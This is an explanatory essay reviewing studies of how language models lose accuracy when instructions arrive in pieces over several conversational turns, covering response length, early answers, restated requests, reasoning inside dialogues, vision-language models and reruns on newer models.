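*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits complete instructions from existing benchmarks across several messages. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take him to have 60. The split version starts with only the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

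GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The tested model could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem, and nobody told it that details were missing. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out. Only the model's best attempt counted, so it had more chances to be right than in a single exchange.

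The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, arithmetic, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. With ten conversations for each instruction, there were more than 200,000 in total. Scores averaged 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces over several turns than when the model got it all at once. Lost information can't explain much of this drop, because models kept 95% of their score when the same pieces came as a bulleted list in one message.

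The table shows how much of its original score each model kept, averaged over the tasks.

| Model | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 104% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 65% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 63% |

Laban and colleagues count o3 and R1 as the reasoning models, and these kept 62% on average, compared with 61% for the other thirteen. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons before it answers, but moving it to the reasoning group would hardly change the result. Reasoning first did not prevent the drop in performance or clearly make it worse.

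Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, the researchers took a model's 90th-percentile score over ten conversations as its best case, and the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores as its unreliability. When the instruction came in pieces, the best case fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The same model given the same pieces might solve a problem in one conversation and fail in the next, as one would expect if an early mistake often decides the outcome.

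### Does the length cause the failures?

Laban and colleagues report that the reasoning models' responses were 33% longer on average, and suggest this may be one reason thinking didn't help. A difference this small suggests that the figure leaves out the thinking traces. To compare short and long responses, the researchers also ranked the ten conversations for each model and instruction by average response length and divided them into fifths. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

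| Task | Shortest responses | Middle fifth | Longest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Software commands | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Table captions | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Document summaries | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

On five of the six tasks, the longest responses scored lowest. Each comparison is between responses from the same model to the same instruction, so differences in model wordiness or problem difficulty can't explain the result. On the sixth task, software commands, the shortest responses scored lowest.

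This is still a correlation, and failure could be causing the length. A correct answer ends the conversation, and answers tend to get longer with each attempt, so failed conversations include more of the long, late attempts, which raises their average. This can't fully explain the pattern, since it also appears in the document summaries, which almost never earn the full score that would end the conversation early. But misunderstanding the task might also cause a model to write more.

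*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), in the version published at ICLR, states in its main text that longer responses tend to contain more assumptions, but the appendix it cites offers this only as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is sensible, but the experiment measured length in characters, and the appendix gives no count of assumptions.

The timing of the first answer was much more strongly associated with success. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of this gap may come from how progress was measured. If the researchers measured it against the number of turns a conversation lasted, a correct first attempt would always count as late, because it ends the conversation.

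There is better evidence that models build on their earlier answers. Entirely correct programs averaged 850 characters when written over several turns, compared with 668 when written from a complete instruction. Correct database queries were also 14% longer when written over several turns. Since all of these answers worked, failure can't explain the extra length. Laban and colleagues attribute it to leftovers from earlier attempts, like the door and window in the paint example.

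### Restating the request and holding back

In a further test, the simulated user said at the end of each conversation that the earlier solutions were wrong, repeated every piece of the request in one message, and asked for another try. GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when the same list of pieces opened a fresh conversation. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern, rising from 50.4 to 66.5 and scoring 84.4 in a fresh conversation.

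In both cases, the final message contained everything the model needed, so something earlier in the conversation must have made its answers worse. The model's own wrong answers seem the likely cause, though the test doesn't separate their effect from that of the user's scattered messages. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to have the model collect their requirements into one instruction and start a new conversation with it. Telling GPT-4o in advance that details might be missing and that it could ask for them raised its average by only about one point.

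*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait to answer while details were missing, and then to answer as they would have if the complete request had come at once. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on tasks split across several turns rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. This supports the idea that answering too early does harm, but the training also improved the final answer, so we can't attribute the whole gain to waiting.

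In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory instead of rereading a growing conversation. This improved accuracy over several turns, and the models remained more accurate than ordinary ones even when they were given the full conversation again. Models seem to learn poorly from a growing conversation, but the result doesn't show whether long replies cause the problem.

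The experiments may also exaggerate the problem, because the simulated users seldom object to a wrong guess. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) makes this criticism and argues that the main difficulty is a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of reasoning depth. Rewriting the user's messages to clarify their intent recovered much of the lost performance. A real person might well point out that the wall behind the bed has no door, but they would first have to notice the assumption, which is harder in a long reply.

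Laban and colleagues tested only tasks whose solutions a program or another model could score. They don't claim that the same thing happens in creative writing, and their results are weak evidence about conversations with someone who wants comfort.

### Too little reasoning inside a dialogue

The opposite problem also occurs. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems in two forms. In the isolated form, the prompt contained only the question and the data. In the dialogue form, the model was a travel assistant for Cambridge, with search and booking tools, and the question came at the end of a conversation. The problems covered eight tasks, such as adding up ticket prices with discounts or finding the last train to arrive before sunset, with 100 examples of each.

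Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a little above 0.70 because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. Scores were substantially lower in the dialogues, especially for the smaller models, but the drop was also statistically significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The replies got shorter too, although the standard dialogue prompt contained no instruction about length. The models generally wrote out long working on the isolated problems, but in the dialogues they often stated an answer first and justified it afterwards. One model, Command A, gave the price of a hotel stay as £1,024, then listed charges of £750, £365 and £73, which add up to £1,188, and still wrote £1,024 as the total. Another said that trains ran every 30 minutes when they ran every hour, then invented departures to match.

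Early guesses by the tested model can't explain these failures. The earlier part of each conversation was a fixed script, including the assistant's lines, and all the necessary data was available by the time of the final question. The models seem to have adopted the manner of a brisk travel agent and skipped the working. Kartáč and colleagues changed one feature at a time to find out why:

- Adding earlier turns of conversation to the isolated problems lowered scores, and merging the user's messages in the dialogues into one raised them.
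- Removing the tools often helped, but not enough to restore the isolated scores.
- Adding two sentences to the isolated problems, one giving the model the role of travel assistant and one asking for a friendly tone, significantly lowered the scores of about half the models. It could also make replies much shorter.
- Limiting dialogue replies to two sentences often lowered scores only slightly further, probably because the replies were already short.

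In another test, the dialogue prompt told the models to take more time if a response required reasoning. Some scores improved, but a large gap remained, and the replies did not get longer. The instruction evidently did not get the models to write out their working as they had on the isolated problems. Since some models improved anyway, length is only a rough measure of how much useful reasoning a reply contains.

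A thinking mode would let the model work out the price in its reasoning trace and then give it in one line. Kartáč and colleagues call this the obvious remedy but didn't test it, because they consider reasoning models too slow and expensive for this kind of service. That may be true of a telephone booking line, but for someone typing to a chatbot about a hotel bill, a few seconds' delay is surely better than a £164 error.

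### Reply length in questions about images

A third study, *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026), helps reconcile these results, though it concerns vision-language models, which take images as well as text and may behave differently from text-only chat models. The researchers separated pictures into layers, most with one object, and asked questions about them. They gave the models the layers and the parts of the question either all at once or over several turns. The table gives the average accuracy of eleven open models, with each model's responses sorted by length.

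| Evidence | Shortest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one turn | 55.8% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 40.8% |
| Over several turns | 49.3% | 48.4% | 46.5% | 44.7% | 41.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly with length before falling when all the evidence came at once, but fell from the start when the evidence came in pieces. Teja and colleagues suggest that extra words can be useful reasoning if the model has the whole scene to reason about, and are mostly hedging if it doesn't. That would also fit the other two studies, since the travel assistants had all the facts and needed more reasoning, while the models in the snowball problem answered before they had the facts.

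However, the rise is only three points, and the researchers sorted responses within each model but not within each question, so harder questions may have drawn longer replies. These longer replies can also be short by ordinary standards. Attempts at an answer in the text-splitting conditions shrank from an average of 86 characters for the first to 57 for the tenth, unlike those in the study by Laban and colleagues. The same questions got answers of 18 characters when asked in one turn.

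These models also recovered fully when the user restated the question. When the picture stayed visible throughout and the question arrived in pieces, accuracy fell from 60.4% to 46.0%, but repeating the complete question at the end raised it to 66.8%. So earlier guesses don't always do lasting damage. The vision-language models had some advantages over GPT-4o, since their instructions warned that information might arrive over several turns, and their earlier replies were probably too brief to affect later ones much.

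### Have newer models improved?

Laban's team repeated the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6. According to The Decoder's February 2026 article *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was largest on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Part of that modest improvement may come from a change in the baseline. The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to getting all the pieces in one message, whereas the original 39% was relative to the complete, unsplit instruction. Measured the new way, the older models lost about 36%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of those older models, lost just 34% even against the complete instruction. Most leading models since GPT-5 can reason before they answer, so the rerun is further evidence that thinking alone doesn't solve the problem.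 But it doesn't compare the same model with thinking on and off, so it doesn't show whether thinking helps at all.

Other recent results are more encouraging. In a September 2026 study by Teja and colleagues, splitting the question over several turns lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's accuracy only from 86.2% to 83.5%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 69.3% to 65.4%. The eleven open models lost 14 points on average. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), from the same month, tested models that look up documents before answering. Accuracy still fell when questions came in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Some other systems lost accuracy when the question was reworded as conversational clues, even before the number of turns could have an effect.

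All of these tests are easier than many real conversations in one respect, because the user's goal stays the same and only the details arrive late. Laban expects bigger losses when people change their minds partway through. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) introduces a test for this that turns fixed tasks into conversations where users also revise what they want. The model then has to discard some of what the user said as well as its own guesses.
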